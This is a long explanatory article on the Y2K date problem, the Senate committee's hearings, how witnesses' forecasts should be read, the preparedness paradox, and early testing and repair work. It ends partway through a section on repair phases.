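# Senate Y2K testimony and the preparedness paradox

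## The date problem, the Senate committee and the preparedness paradox

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K problem, was a fault in computers that stored the year as two digits and so could read 00 as 1900, or reject it. In 1998 and 1999, officials, engineers and consultants warned the United States Congress that the fault might interrupt electricity, banking, medical care and trade at the rollover, the change of date from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion finding and repairing faulty systems. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported hundreds of computer errors in the first two months of 2000, most of them quickly corrected, and no serious disruption.

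People drew opposite conclusions from that quiet day, and some concluded that the repairs had worked. On 29 February 2000 the Senate agreed without objection to a resolution crediting the committee and its leaders with avoiding "the first potential catastrophe of the new century". The Congressional Record printed it as *Congratulating and Thanking Chairman Robert F. Bennett* (2000). The Deseret News reported Bennett as saying of the money that "it was very much worth it". These judgements were not independent, since Bennett chaired the committee and three of the five senators who submitted the resolution sat on it.

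Others concluded that there had never been much to fear, and that government and industry had overreacted. A harsher version, that salesmen had invented the emergency, predated the rollover. In February 1999 the committee had already complained, in its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), of news stories that dismissed Y2K as a hoax to sell computer equipment, and of others that dwelt on a handful of survivalists. Both camps would have expected an uneventful 1 January.

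### A year in two digits

A program that calculates someone's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. If it stores years as two digits, it correctly gives the age of a person born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but in 2000 it gives 00 − 65 = −65. The program may then stop or print the absurd age. If its age field has no room for a minus sign, it may instead record 65 and treat a 35-year-old as someone of retirement age. That last error is in one way the worst, because nobody who looked at the number would suspect it. The committee likewise distinguished between a crash, an obviously wrong output, and bad data that users discover only much later, when they must correct all the accumulated errors.

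Programs that used two-digit years also compared and sorted dates incorrectly. They treated a credit card that expired in 00 as one that had expired almost a century earlier, so card systems and others that handled future dates failed well before the rollover. The year 2000 was also a leap year, which century years normally are not, because it divides by 400. Nunno (1999) warned in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, that badly designed products would miss the extra day.

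Programmers used two-digit years to save money. In the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, memory cost about $1 per byte. When the committee wrote in 1999, a dollar bought about a million bytes. Clerks entered data on punched cards with 80 columns, one character to a column, so writing 1965 instead of 65 took two more columns for every date. The programmers knew they were building in a defect, but they assumed their programs would be discarded long before 2000.

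In a Senate debate on 2 March 1999, which the Congressional Record (1999) prints in full, Bennett explained that later programmers laid new code over the old, so a system could look modern and still have a two-digit date buried at the bottom. New software could have used four digits internally, but it had to exchange data with older software, and translating at every exchange added cost. Two-digit years therefore stayed in use after memory was no longer expensive enough to justify them. Managers had little reason to replace them. A repair brought in no new customers, was hard to justify to shareholders or taxpayers, and might fail, leaving the manager to take the blame.

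The same fault could occur in an embedded system, a chip with fixed software inside other equipment, such as a valve controller or a medical device. Most chips neither store nor process dates, Nunno noted, but manufacturers sold billions of them a year, so even a tiny faulty fraction could do great damage. Correcting a year field in a chip or program was technically simple, but it was hard to find every one and test each corrected system with all the others it interacted with.

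### How one failure was supposed to spread

A wrong age in a pension file is a nuisance. Warnings of large-scale disruption also depended on the claim that failures would cascade, with a breakdown in one organisation disabling others whose own computers worked.

The most familiar way for a failure to spread was through suppliers. Bennett told the Senate that General Motors depended on tens of thousands of outside firms and, like other manufacturers at the time, kept little stock. Many of those firms were medium-sized, too large to fall back on paper and too small to spend on repairs as a big bank could. Bennett had once run a small company whose essential component came from Taiwan. If the Taiwanese factory had stopped, the company would have had nothing to sell, and the much bigger business that bought from it would have lost a major product line.

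An unrepaired system might also send false dates to a repaired one and corrupt its records, so a bank or agency that had fixed its own systems was still exposed to errors from organizations that had not. Bennett raised a subtler problem at the committee's first hearing, published as *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (1998). Two systems might each handle the year 2000 correctly but fail to work together because their owners had made incompatible repairs.

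Everything else depends on electricity, and Bennett ranked it first among the risks, since a computer in perfect order is useless once its battery runs down. The power grid in turn depends on telephone lines, which carry the signals that keep it in balance, and on railways with computer-controlled switches, which bring coal to power stations. A failure in telephones or transport might therefore cause a power failure, which would then stop more telephones and trains.

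The committee began that hearing, on 12 June 1998, with a simulation of how an outage spreads. Lynn Hobbie of Madison Gas and Electric and Cole Price of Wisconsin Public Power modelled a very hot day from the previous summer, when several generating plants in their region were already out of service. They first removed a large plant in southern Wisconsin, which worsened the low voltage in the region. They then simulated the loss of a smaller plant in the north, which caused a blackout because the plant was closer to the trouble, and its location mattered more than its size.

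The demonstration impressed the senators, but it was weaker evidence of the Y2K risk than it seemed. Hobbie and Price had made clear that they were not experts on Y2K. Their model left out the automatic protection that would have produced rolling brownouts instead of a collapse in a real emergency. When Senator Christopher Dodd asked whether a failure in New England could spread across the country, Price answered that an outage might cascade if operators lost control of it, "but that is usually unlikely". The simulation also began with a plant already lost, so it did not show whether a date fault would stop a plant in the first place.

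The cascade argument was right that systems depended on one another, but weak on how likely a cascade was. Each step required an initial failure and then the failure of safeguards such as protective equipment, spare capacity and staff who could do the job by hand. A strong argument on the other side is that a shared date fault could strike many plants, exchanges and suppliers within the same few hours, whereas ordinary breakdowns mostly happen one at a time. A reserve that covers one lost plant may not cover ten. The committee's first report took a middle position, treating local and regional outages as a distinct possibility and a prolonged national blackout as unlikely.

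### The committee and its powers

Bennett, a Utah Republican, came to the subject through banking. As chairman of a Senate subcommittee on financial services and technology, he held a first hearing on Y2K in July 1997 and found that federal bank examiners were not asking banks about the problem and that the regulators' own computers would not work in 2000. The hearings had some effect. Bennett's son-in-law, who worked for a major bank, said at a family gathering that the examiners were now thinking only about Y2K.

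Reaching other industries was harder. The subcommittee could press the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, to demand disclosure of Y2K risks. But its staff heard privately that many corporations would rather pay a fine than see their share price drop. Bennett and Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties for a body with a wider remit.

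The Senate created the Y2K committee on 2 April 1998, by a unanimous vote on Senate Resolution 208, with Bennett as chairman and Dodd as vice chairman. Government Executive (1998) reported that it would have seven members, four Republicans and three Democrats, and $575,000 a year. The chairman and the senior Democrat of the Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, joined ex officio. The Y2K committee's mandate was to study the date problem's effects on government and private business and to make recommendations. "We have no authority to pass any laws," Dodd told the Senate in March 1999. To make up for this, the leadership chose members who also sat on committees with that power, such as Judiciary and Armed Services.

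The committee could ask questions in public. By the time it disbanded on 29 February 2000, it had held 35 hearings, written hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, and issued three reports, in February 1999, September 1999 and on its last day. It credited the letters with moving responsibility for Y2K from technicians to top managers. It also ran surveys, some very small. The survey for the first hearing covered ten large electricity, oil and gas firms. Two had finished assessing their automated systems, and none had completed a contingency plan for continuing to work if a system failed because of Y2K. Bennett acknowledged that ten firms could not represent the industry. The committee likened the larger surveys to letting students grade their own tests, because they mostly recorded what companies chose to say about themselves.

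Members of the committee contributed to two laws. Bennett introduced the Senate bill that led to the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, Public Law 105-271, of 19 October 1998. It limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith, so that fear of lawsuits would not stop them from sharing what they knew. Dodd helped to pass the Y2K Act, Public Law 106-37, of 20 July 1999, which was meant to discourage frivolous suits and encourage parties to settle problems before going to court. The Office of the Federal Register's entry for the *Y2K Act* (1999) confirms this number. The committee's final report mistakenly gives 106-31, the serial number of the committee's own second report. When President Clinton signed the act (1999), he hoped that it would screen out frivolous claims without "unduly burdening legitimate suits".

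Much of the practical coordination happened outside the Senate. In February 1998 Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office. The council organised more than 20 working groups, in which federal agencies and trade associations shared information about a single industry. According to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), the council's information centre worked around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, and the council continued until the end of March in case the leap day caused trouble. In the House of Representatives, a subcommittee under Stephen Horn held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Horn later issued quarterly report cards on the readiness of federal agencies.

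The committee had no legislative power and relied mainly on publicity. Raising awareness was one of its stated goals. Bennett liked to say that it had to be Paul Revere, who warned that British troops were coming, without becoming Chicken Little, who cried that the sky was falling. Its warnings were meant to change the outcome they described, which matters when reading its hearings as evidence. A correct warning that hospitals will fail unless they act can lead them to act and prevent the failure. But the hospitals would also keep working if they had never been in danger.

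### The preparedness paradox

This difficulty is known as the preparedness paradox, the tendency of successful precautions to make a danger look as if it had never been serious. If health officials detect an outbreak early and contain it before it causes mass deaths, there is no plain evidence that they were needed, so their success makes it easier to call their work a waste.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its current meaning. General Omar Bradley used it in July 1949, at a congressional hearing on a proposed toll crossing of San Francisco Bay, to describe a dilemma in military planning. Readiness can cost enough to bankrupt a country, but the army cannot do its job without that spending. Bradley's version did not involve people misjudging a danger afterwards. In 2014 Aino Ruggiero and Marita Vos applied the phrase to officials who want the public to be ready for terrorist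 attacks but do not trust the public's abilities. The consultancy Roland Berger used it in 2017 to describe aerospace executives who felt well prepared for political upheavals they could not influence, and badly prepared for technical changes they could. The phrase came back into wider use with the COVID-19 pandemic, now referring to precautions that hide their own value, and writers have since applied it to Y2K.

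The preparedness paradox fits some cases better than others. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the fact that people no longer talk about acid rain and the ozone hole as a sign that neither had been worth worrying about, although both had receded because of deliberate action. The term is harder to apply to Y2K. Its usual definition describes the public's later indifference as a mistake, which presupposes that the precautions prevented the harm. Sceptics dispute this about Y2K, so telling them that the danger only looks small because the repairs worked assumes the answer.

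The quiet rollover was evidence for the sceptics, though far from proof. Unrepaired systems might have caused a disaster, or only scattered errors. By Bayes' rule, the odds between these two hypotheses after the rollover equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of a quiet day under each. If everyone had been sure that the repairs would succeed, both probabilities would have been close to 1, and the quiet day would have barely changed the odds. But few people were sure. In February 1999 the committee expected the federal government to miss the deadline for some of its mission-critical systems, those without which an agency cannot do its main work, and it cited a survey in which more than 40 per cent of small businesses planned to do nothing. If, for illustration, a serious danger with patchy repairs had an even chance of passing quietly and a minor danger was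 certain to, the quiet day halves the odds in favour of the serious danger. The evidence is weaker to the extent that organisations caught up during 1999.

### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel over Y2K comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

The date fault was real. Anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, and cards with an expiry date of 00 had caused trouble years before 2000. People who called Y2K a hoax usually had a better argument, that the danger was exaggerated, but they overstated it into a claim that a single test could refute.

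Whether the fault would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had repaired it is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened under a different course of action. No one observed a United States that had done nothing, so the evidence has to be indirect. Proof that the fault was real does not answer the question, because a program can get the date wrong without stopping a power station. The indirect evidence is mixed, and the committee itself found the low level of disruption in less prepared countries "somewhat surprising".

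Knowing whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe does not settle whether the spending was the right size either. The repairs might have been worth their cost even if the worst they prevented was a year of wrong bills and late payments, because those errors are expensive too. Or a few critical systems might have threatened a catastrophe while much of the money went on office machines that could safely have been left to fix on failure, the policy of repairing a system only after it breaks. The committee overlooked this second possibility when it concluded that the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". This treats a lesser effort as inaction, though a country could have acted while spending half as much, starting with power stations and hospitals.

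## What witnesses told the committee

Michehl Gent was president of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the power industry's organisation for keeping the grid reliable. Near the end of the committee's first hearing, on 12 June 1998, he said he was comforted to have read in that morning's news of a 40 per cent chance of making it through the year 2000. Bennett answered, "Do not be. That is my assessment."

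According to the transcript published by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Bennett meant a 40 per cent chance that the grid would fail, so Gent had either reversed the figure or was joking. Bennett said that if the date change came that weekend, there was a "100 percent probability that the grid would fail". Because it was 18 months away and people would be working on the problem, he put the chance at 40 per cent. He said he would revise the figure when NERC finished a study of the industry's readiness, perhaps down to 30, 25 or 20 per cent, or back up to 50.

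Bennett's forecast was conditional. He put the chance of a power failure at 100 per cent if the United States stopped repairing its systems in June 1998, but the repairs continued. He put the chance at 40 per cent under the conditions he actually expected, which left a 60 per cent chance that the lights would stay on.

Even the 40 per cent is a mixture, because Bennett did not know how much work the utilities would get done:

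P(failure) = P(repairs finished) × P(failure if finished) + P(repairs unfinished) × P(failure if unfinished)

If he thought that an unrepaired grid was certain to fail and a repaired one was safe, the 40 per cent was his guess at the chance that the utilities would not finish the repairs. He did not say how he had reached that figure or what he meant by "fail", which could cover anything from a continent-wide blackout to an evening's outage in one state.

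Gent disputed the chairman's 100 per cent. He said midnight would cross the continent one time zone at a time, so operators could learn from the first failures within an hour. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as Gent himself had explained, the North American grid consists of four large regions, and all the utilities within a region run in step. People in Manitoba feel a disturbance in Miami as much as people in Tampa do. An hour's notice might help an engineer in Chicago fix the same fault that had just appeared in New York, but it would not stop the New York disturbance from reaching Chicago.

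Bennett declined to pursue the point, saying that the grid was not going to fail that weekend and so the debate would be "a worthless kind of intellectual exercise". The one engineer who challenged the senator's answer got no reply. Perhaps the debate was worthless to a chairman who wanted utilities to hurry, but people have argued since 2000 about the same question of what would have happened without further repairs.

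### Ten utilities, and regulators without figures

Much of Bennett's pessimism came from the staff survey of ten large utilities. Experts had told his banking subcommittee that a major firm still at the assessment stage could not be ready in time. Eight of the ten were still at that stage and therefore "in serious trouble". Together the ten firms served more than 50 million people and 3,000 hospitals.

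The full results were less one-sided than his opening statement. All ten firms said they would finish in time, and nine had at least begun a contingency plan. The committee's staff called such assurances about finishing in time "little more than a hope". They also thought the rest of the industry was probably worse off, since these ten were among its largest firms and had the most money to spend.

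Gary Gardner of the American Gas Association, a trade group, presented a more optimistic survey at the same hearing. Of 49 gas companies, 93 per cent had finished inventorying and assessing their software. Ninety per cent were very confident of fixing it by the end of 1999, and 71 per cent were very confident about their embedded systems. Gardner also reported that 84 per cent were repairing or testing their embedded systems or had finished, although the figures for those stages in the appendix to his statement add up to only 76 per cent. The two surveys do not strictly conflict, because the committee's staff had asked electricity and oil firms as well as gas companies, and Gardner's best figures measured executives' confidence. Only 47 per cent of the gas companies in his survey had a contingency plan.

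All morning, the senators had trouble judging how far to trust these answers. Dodd read out replies from one of the ten utilities, a company with more than $20 billion a year in revenue. Asked how many systems Y2K might affect, it had written, "We have numerous systems. It would not be cost-beneficial to count them." Koskinen, who chaired the President's council on Y2K, said that if this was true, the company might face an insurmountable task, but that its lawyers might have told it to be vague. Gent found the answer inconceivable. Charles Siebenthal of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organisation, suggested that the head office of a holding company might not know what its many subsidiaries were doing. The senators had no way to find out whether the reply reflected negligence, legal caution or a head office's ignorance.

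The government's own reports were no more reliable. That morning's Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had checked 430 systems the department listed as ready for 2000 and estimated that between 265 and 338 of them had never received the required certification. An uncertified system might still work, but senior officials were using the list to plan. Koskinen told Senator Jon Kyl that nobody was trying to mislead: "If they were, we would have much better numbers." Koskinen had also testified that 71 per cent of mission-critical systems were ready in the nine agencies with the best ratings. Dodd pointed out that most of those agencies were small, and that the figure was 31 per cent at big departments such as Defense.

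The regulators admitted that they did not know how prepared the power industry was. Elizabeth Moler, the deputy secretary of energy, said her department had no comprehensive picture of electricity and hoped to have a better one in September. James Hoecker, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, called the evidence on oil and gas "completely anecdotal". Neither could order a company to assess its systems. Kyl had asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about power and telephones, and it replied by letter that it had assessed neither. Only Shirley Jackson, who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could demand answers. She had written to every operator of a nuclear plant, expected replies in August and planned inspections at 12 sites. She would decide by 30 September 1999 whether any plant had to shut down, early enough for other sources of power to replace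 it.

Dodd told the hearing that he would not want to be in an aeroplane, an elevator or a hospital on New Year's Eve. He qualified this with "based on where we are today" and "barring some tremendous changes", so it was a conditional forecast like Bennett's. He was less careful about electricity, where he thought the only remaining question was how severe the disruptions would be.

Bennett mentioned an oil refinery and a power station that had failed Y2K tests. Otherwise, the senators based their forecasts that day on how many firms had finished each stage of the work and how many months remained. Being behind schedule is good evidence that faults will remain on 1 January 2000, but much weaker evidence of what those faults will do.

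### The consultant and the engineers

Louis Marcoccia made the most categorical prediction of the day, with no probability or conditions attached. He was president of a consulting firm, MTS/PeopleSource, and advised Duke Energy, Washington Gas and Baltimore Gas and Electric. He said the utilities had failed their stockholders, partners and customers, and that this "will cause major disruptions here in the United States and overseas".

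He told the committee that the real deadline for mission-critical systems was 31 December 1998. A firm had to run its repaired programs through a complete year-end and use the annual factory shutdown to test embedded systems. Some projects would run late, testing with outside partners would take up 1999, and replacing a large piece of equipment took 12 to 18 months. Any program that calculated one year ahead would also have to handle dates in 2000 from 1 January 1999. By his schedule, a firm should have had 60 per cent of its systems tested and back in use by June 1998. Most utilities were still assessing their systems, and he cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that assessment made up 4 per cent of the whole job.

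This is a strong argument that the utilities were behind, but Marcoccia hardly defended his claim that "major disruptions" would follow. He argued that if one component fails, the whole process it belongs to fails, which the engineers denied. He also said that a satellite positioning system used by oil tankers would stop working in 1999. He said he was not an engineer, but that no engineer had ever told him he was wrong. Siebenthal gave the date as 20 August 1999 and said he did not know why it was a problem. He understood that the Air Force was fixing the satellites and that owners would have to fix their own receivers.

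Siebenthal had the most direct evidence, since his institute collected test results from 74 companies, and its American members owned more than 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity. He said the tests had so far mostly turned up nuisances, such as wrong dates on screens, and the instruments and controllers seemed largely unaffected. But he added that engineers had mostly tested single components away from the running plant, and that the first tests of larger control systems had given conflicting results.

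Gent agreed with Marcoccia that utilities would not find, fix and test every fault. But grid operators plan every day for the sudden loss of equipment, and NERC proposed to treat Y2K as a very large case of the same problem, with backup plans for the faults that were missed. Gent also knew of utilities that had found bad code, corrected it and put it back into service, which Marcoccia had said he was not hearing about. James Rubright, an executive at the pipeline company Sonat, testified that gas pipelines had mechanical and pneumatic controls as well as digital ones, and that staff could override the automatic equipment by hand. He said the pipelines would stay safe even if digital devices failed, but he relied on further repairs, and on suppliers and telephone companies doing their part, to keep the gas flowing.

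Marcoccia counted unrepaired systems, while the engineers asked what a network does when some of its parts break. The engineers' question was better, but in June 1998 they had only preliminary answers, and none of them suggested leaving the systems unrepaired.

### October 1998: Gartner's percentages

Koskinen testified again on 2 October 1998, at a hearing on how states, counties and cities were preparing (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000*, 1999). He expected some problems whatever anyone did, because nobody would find every faulty system and chip. He worried that many failures at once would strain emergency services. In his worst case, to which he gave no probability, a town might lose its power plant, water treatment and transport at the same time, while other towns asked for the same help. He also advised people not to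 rush out to buy generators before anyone knew where outages were possible. Lacy Suiter of FEMA reported that 34 of the agency's 49 mission-critical systems were ready. FEMA had by then begun to assess the emergency services, which was progress since its letter to Kyl.

Five days later, the committee heard from Lou Marcoccio, a research director at Gartner (not the consultant Marcoccia). In the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), he explained that Gartner surveyed 15,000 companies in 87 countries, graded each on the progress of its repairs, and combined the grades with a history of past failures. It then sorted industries into four groups. Gartner predicted that 15 per cent of companies in the best-prepared group would have at least one mission-critical failure, compared with 33, 50 and 66 per cent in the other three.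 He said that insurance, investment services and banking were furthest ahead, while health care, education, farming, food processing and, to his surprise, oil were dangerously behind.

Gartner sorted countries in the same way. The examples below are ones that Marcoccio gave, except for the third row, which Bennett read out.

| Companies that would have at least one mission-critical failure | Examples |
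|---|---|
| 15% | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Netherlands |
| 33% | Brazil, Chile, Finland, France, Hungary |
| 50% | Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela |
| 66% | Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Chad, China |

Bennett opened the hearing with the most alarming of these numbers, saying that 66 per cent of companies in critical industries such as health care and food processing would probably have a mission-critical failure. Gartner's industry figures were worldwide, though an American listener could easily have taken this one to describe American hospitals. Its figure for the United States, across all industries and company sizes, was 15 per cent.

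A company can also have "at least one failure" when nearly all its systems work. If it has 50 critical systems, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, it can expect 49 to work. But the chance that all 50 work is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure. Marcoccio did say that a mission-critical failure was likely to interrupt business, and he put the cost of recovering from one at between $20,000 and $3.5 million. Forecasts of one company in ten thousand and two in three are very different, but neither is an estimate of how much of the economy would stop.

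His forecast for power was much milder than Bennett's in June. He expected American power losses and telephone trouble to be "isolated and minor", with most of the difficulty at small community power companies. In the worst-prepared countries he expected widespread but moderate power cuts, and extremely severe problems in government services. He thought only about one embedded chip in 100,000 would fail. He expected most of the chip failures at midnight, but he corrected the popular idea that everything would happen then. Failures in ordinary computer systems had already begun, he said, and would run at a steady rate through 2000 and go on into 2002.

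Bennett said that Y2K could deal the world economy a devastating blow "if these predictions are correct and nothing is done" in the 450 days left. Marcoccio set no such condition when he said that companies "will experience" failures. His percentages already allowed for repair time. A medium-sized company needed 30 months on average to repair its critical systems, so one that began on the day of the hearing would finish in April 2001. He therefore seems to have been forecasting what would happen if work went on as usual, and Bennett turned this into a warning about doing nothing.

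The questioning afterwards shows how a questioner's own scenario could enter the record as testimony. Marcoccio had said that 10 per cent of failures would last three days or longer. Bennett feared that people would find this reassuring and invited him to correct the impression. Marcoccio replied that 10 per cent of many millions was a great many, and that some failures would last more than 15 days. Bennett then suggested that some poor countries might drop off "the radar screen" for years. Their customers would find other suppliers and never come back, television would show starving children, and the United States would send troops, as it had to Somalia. He asked whether he was overstating it. Marcoccio said that this was definitely possible in some countries, an answer that gave the committee very little information about how likely it was.

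### The 700,000 small firms

Bennett also announced that William Dennis, a researcher at the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small companies, would warn of over 700,000 small firms "at risk of closing their doors or being severely crippled". Dennis gave a lower figure in his spoken testimony. He said about 330,000 small businesses planned to do nothing before 2000 and depended on computers so heavily that they would lose at least 85 per cent of production or sales without them. The number roughly doubled under a somewhat looser test of dependence.

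Dennis was counting firms that a computer failure would badly hurt, and he had not estimated how many firms would have a failure. His 330,000 included shops whose computers had no fault, if they relied on those computers and their owners had no plans. He said closing would mean shutting for a period until somebody fixed the fault, although "closing their doors" sounds more permanent.

The figures came from interviews in late April 1998. They were old by then, and Dennis was about to repeat the survey. He expected the new answers to be much more encouraging, because small business owners deal with the most pressing problems first. He admitted that he was speaking from experience and had no data yet. It was unusual for a witness at these hearings to tell the committee that a worrying number would probably improve.

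Bennett called Laurene West, a nurse from Salt Lake City, before any of the business witnesses. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the centre of her brain, and she needed daily medication to stop it returning, as well as intravenous antibiotics for an infection that no known oral antibiotic could treat. Without a steady supply of drugs and a coordinated effort by the health service, she said, "I will die." She asked for patients to be allowed to collect 90 days' worth of medicine at the end of 1999 instead of the usual 30, and for a national programme to teach them how to prepare. But a stockpile would not have been enough for West herself, because her antibiotics kept for only two weeks and she received them through a device that had to measure the dose exactly.

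West knew a great deal about her illness and had spent 14 years working on medical information systems. Her testimony shows how much a failure of drug supplies would have mattered, but not how likely one was. She told the senators, "There is no harm in overreacting to this issue." That was close to true for somebody in her position, but it is less true for a whole country, where stockpiling can empty the pharmacies. Bennett himself had said in June that panic was his greatest fear.

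### A milder message at home, a darker one abroad

The committee's first report, published on 2 March 1999, was less pessimistic about the United States than its chairman, Bennett, had been in June 1998. In the summary, quoted in Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999), the committee wrote that talk of the death of civilisation was "greatly exaggerated", but that the problem was "very real" and needed more work "to avert serious disruptions". The committee now thought a long national blackout unlikely, whereas in June Bennett had given the grid a 40 per cent chance of failing.

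Barr (1999), in *US Senate Y2K Report 3/2/1999*, a Washington Post article on the launch, reported that Dodd said the committee wanted to discount "the Y2K survivalist mentality". Dodd had earlier advised people to avoid hospitals and elevators. Bennett, by then focused on risks overseas, saw a "high probability of economic impact" in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia, with unknown consequences after that. The senators warned that breakdowns might set off civil unrest in some countries.

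Some people who followed the subject were still worried. Bruce Webster, whose book *The Y2K Survival Guide* was on sale that year, published *Darker Than You Think* (1999), a commentary on the Senate report, the day after the report came out.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had been asking about other countries since a field hearing in New York on 6 July 1998 (*International Banking & Finance*, 1998). In its first report, the committee promised to put more emphasis on them in 1999 and to return to the American industries it had examined in 1998. It held international hearings on 5 March and 13 October 1999, and a hearing on 28 September on what failures in Russia might mean for American policy (*Y2K & Russia*, 1999).

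The best-known foreign forecast came from Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for science and technology. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages to cost $US1.1 trillion* reported that he told the committee Russia, Ukraine, China and Indonesia were likely to have "significant" failures. He was also concerned about small and medium-sized businesses overseas, because large companies that kept little stock depended on them, and he expected some foreign governments and firms to move money into the United States for safety. Although "likely" gives a rough probability, the forecast of "significant" failures is very difficult to prove wrong because it does not specify how many failures, or what kind, would count.

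At the hearing on 13 October, State Department and CIA officials warned that problems might last for several weeks after New Year, especially in telecommunications, and might get worse. Gershwin said that how long they lasted would depend mainly on the quality of contingency planning, according to Government Executive's *Officials say Y2K effects could linger for weeks* (1999). Bennett's odds in June 1998 had depended on how much the utilities could repair in 18 months, but with eleven weeks left, Gershwin's forecast depended on how well people could manage once their systems had failed.

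In *Y2K*, his testimony to two House subcommittees on 4 November, Koskinen (1999) rejected "doomsday" stories that the date change would launch nuclear weapons or halt international trade, saying that no available information supported them. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had also become less worried about embedded systems. It wrote in its final report that its hearings and other work in late 1999 had revealed a much lower failure rate in embedded chips than people had predicted.

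### Whom the committee heard

In the same final report, the committee said that testimony and the available research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it the threat was real. So it matters who the witnesses were and what they stood to gain.

Most witnesses ran, regulated or represented the systems they were talking about. The first food hearing, on 5 February 1999, was typical. The first report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists the witnesses as the chairman of the Senate's agriculture committee, the secretary of agriculture, executives from Cargill Foods and Suiza Foods, and the president of the Arizona Farm Bureau. People like these know their own operations far better than an outsider does, but they also have customers and shareholders to reassure. Some large companies preferred to stay away, and Senator Gordon Smith said in October 1998 that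 he had had trouble persuading the bigger retailers and food processors to come.

A few witnesses sold help with Y2K, and Marcoccia spoke openly about profiting from it. He told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that he had signed up 38 major companies and in 18 months had gone "from being in debt to being a multi-millionaire". He seems to have meant this as proof that large companies now took him seriously, though a sceptic would see a financial interest in the problem. But he had worked on it since 1991, years before it made him rich, when he ran the Y2K project at New York City's transit authority and, by his account, most people thought he was nuts.

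Gartner also earned part of its income from Y2K work. After meeting its chief executive, Dodd said in June that the firm handled the problem for about 98 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Yet its research director, Marcoccio, described American power losses as isolated and minor rather than predicting widespread blackouts, which suggests that money alone did not shape testimony. Some of the most reassuring evidence at the June hearing also came from the work of a consulting firm, Stone and Webster. It indicated that gas utilities typically had fewer than ten critical operating systems and could correct the faulty ones in under a year.

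Other witnesses wanted something from Congress. Rubright asked it to limit companies' liability for Y2K failures. Rod Rodrigue, who ran a federally supported programme for small manufacturers in Maine, asked for more money. His programme had helped about 50 manufacturers, and he thought 500 or 600 would need help. Both men and the committee stood to benefit if the problem was seen as serious but still solvable, though that doesn't make the testimony false.

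At least in June 1998, none of the committee's witnesses thought that unrepaired systems would do little harm. Gent and Siebenthal came closest to that view, but both were organising repairs. The committee heard the dismissive view in October, though only second-hand, from Harold Schild, who ran the Tillamook dairy cooperative in Oregon. He said that some of the dairy executives he talked to saw nothing in Y2K beyond "computer industry hype", while others expected the electronic world to stop. His own cooperative was spending more than a million dollars on the problem.

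The senators' purpose strongly influenced the testimony. Bennett closed the June hearing by saying he had called it to raise awareness and get people to act. Dodd had earlier urged Koskinen to tell the committee "where the bad news is", because there was still time to do something about it. That was a sensible request from a legislator deciding where to press for action. The record the committee built in 1998 is therefore a better guide to what most needed repair than to how the country as a whole would have fared.

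## What tests and repairs found before the deadline

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system failed, and nobody could enter or leave. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. Robert Eaton, Chrysler's chairman, said the test had produced "a lot of surprises". *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) takes this account from a 1999 report by the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center. Martyn Thomas had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the work at first hand and had earned money from it.

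Tests like this are the best evidence that the date fault was real, because they do not depend on anyone's judgement of how 2000 would go. They are much weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because people retell the story of a locked factory and forget the factories where nothing happened. Some of the stories were also false. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained of internet rumours about massive test failures "that turn out to be gross misstatements". A test result is most useful when the tester reported it directly and said how many systems had passed.

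### Working through a repair project

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, divided Y2K work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Its September 1997 assessment guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, set out these phases. GAO used the same title, with different subtitles, for many of its Y2K publications.

The first job was to make an inventory of every computer, program and piece of equipment that might handle dates. Bank regulators had urged banks to do this as early as June 1996, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Many other organisations discovered during the repairs that their inventories were wrong or did not exist. Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998) reported that the Navy had five full-time staff to oversee work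 on more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 personal computers and servers. The Navy had planned to finish its assessment by June 1997 but took until December, and it did not issue an approved management plan until January 1998.

Assessment meant working out which items on the list used dates, which of those would go wrong, and which the organisation could not do without. The committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs and counted more than 500 programming languages in use, so no single tool could find every date. Programmers had also used dates as signals. Thomas describes programs in which the year 99 marked the last record in a file, and others in which 00 marked a record to ignore. A program that used 99 this way could malfunction in 1999, a year earlier than expected.

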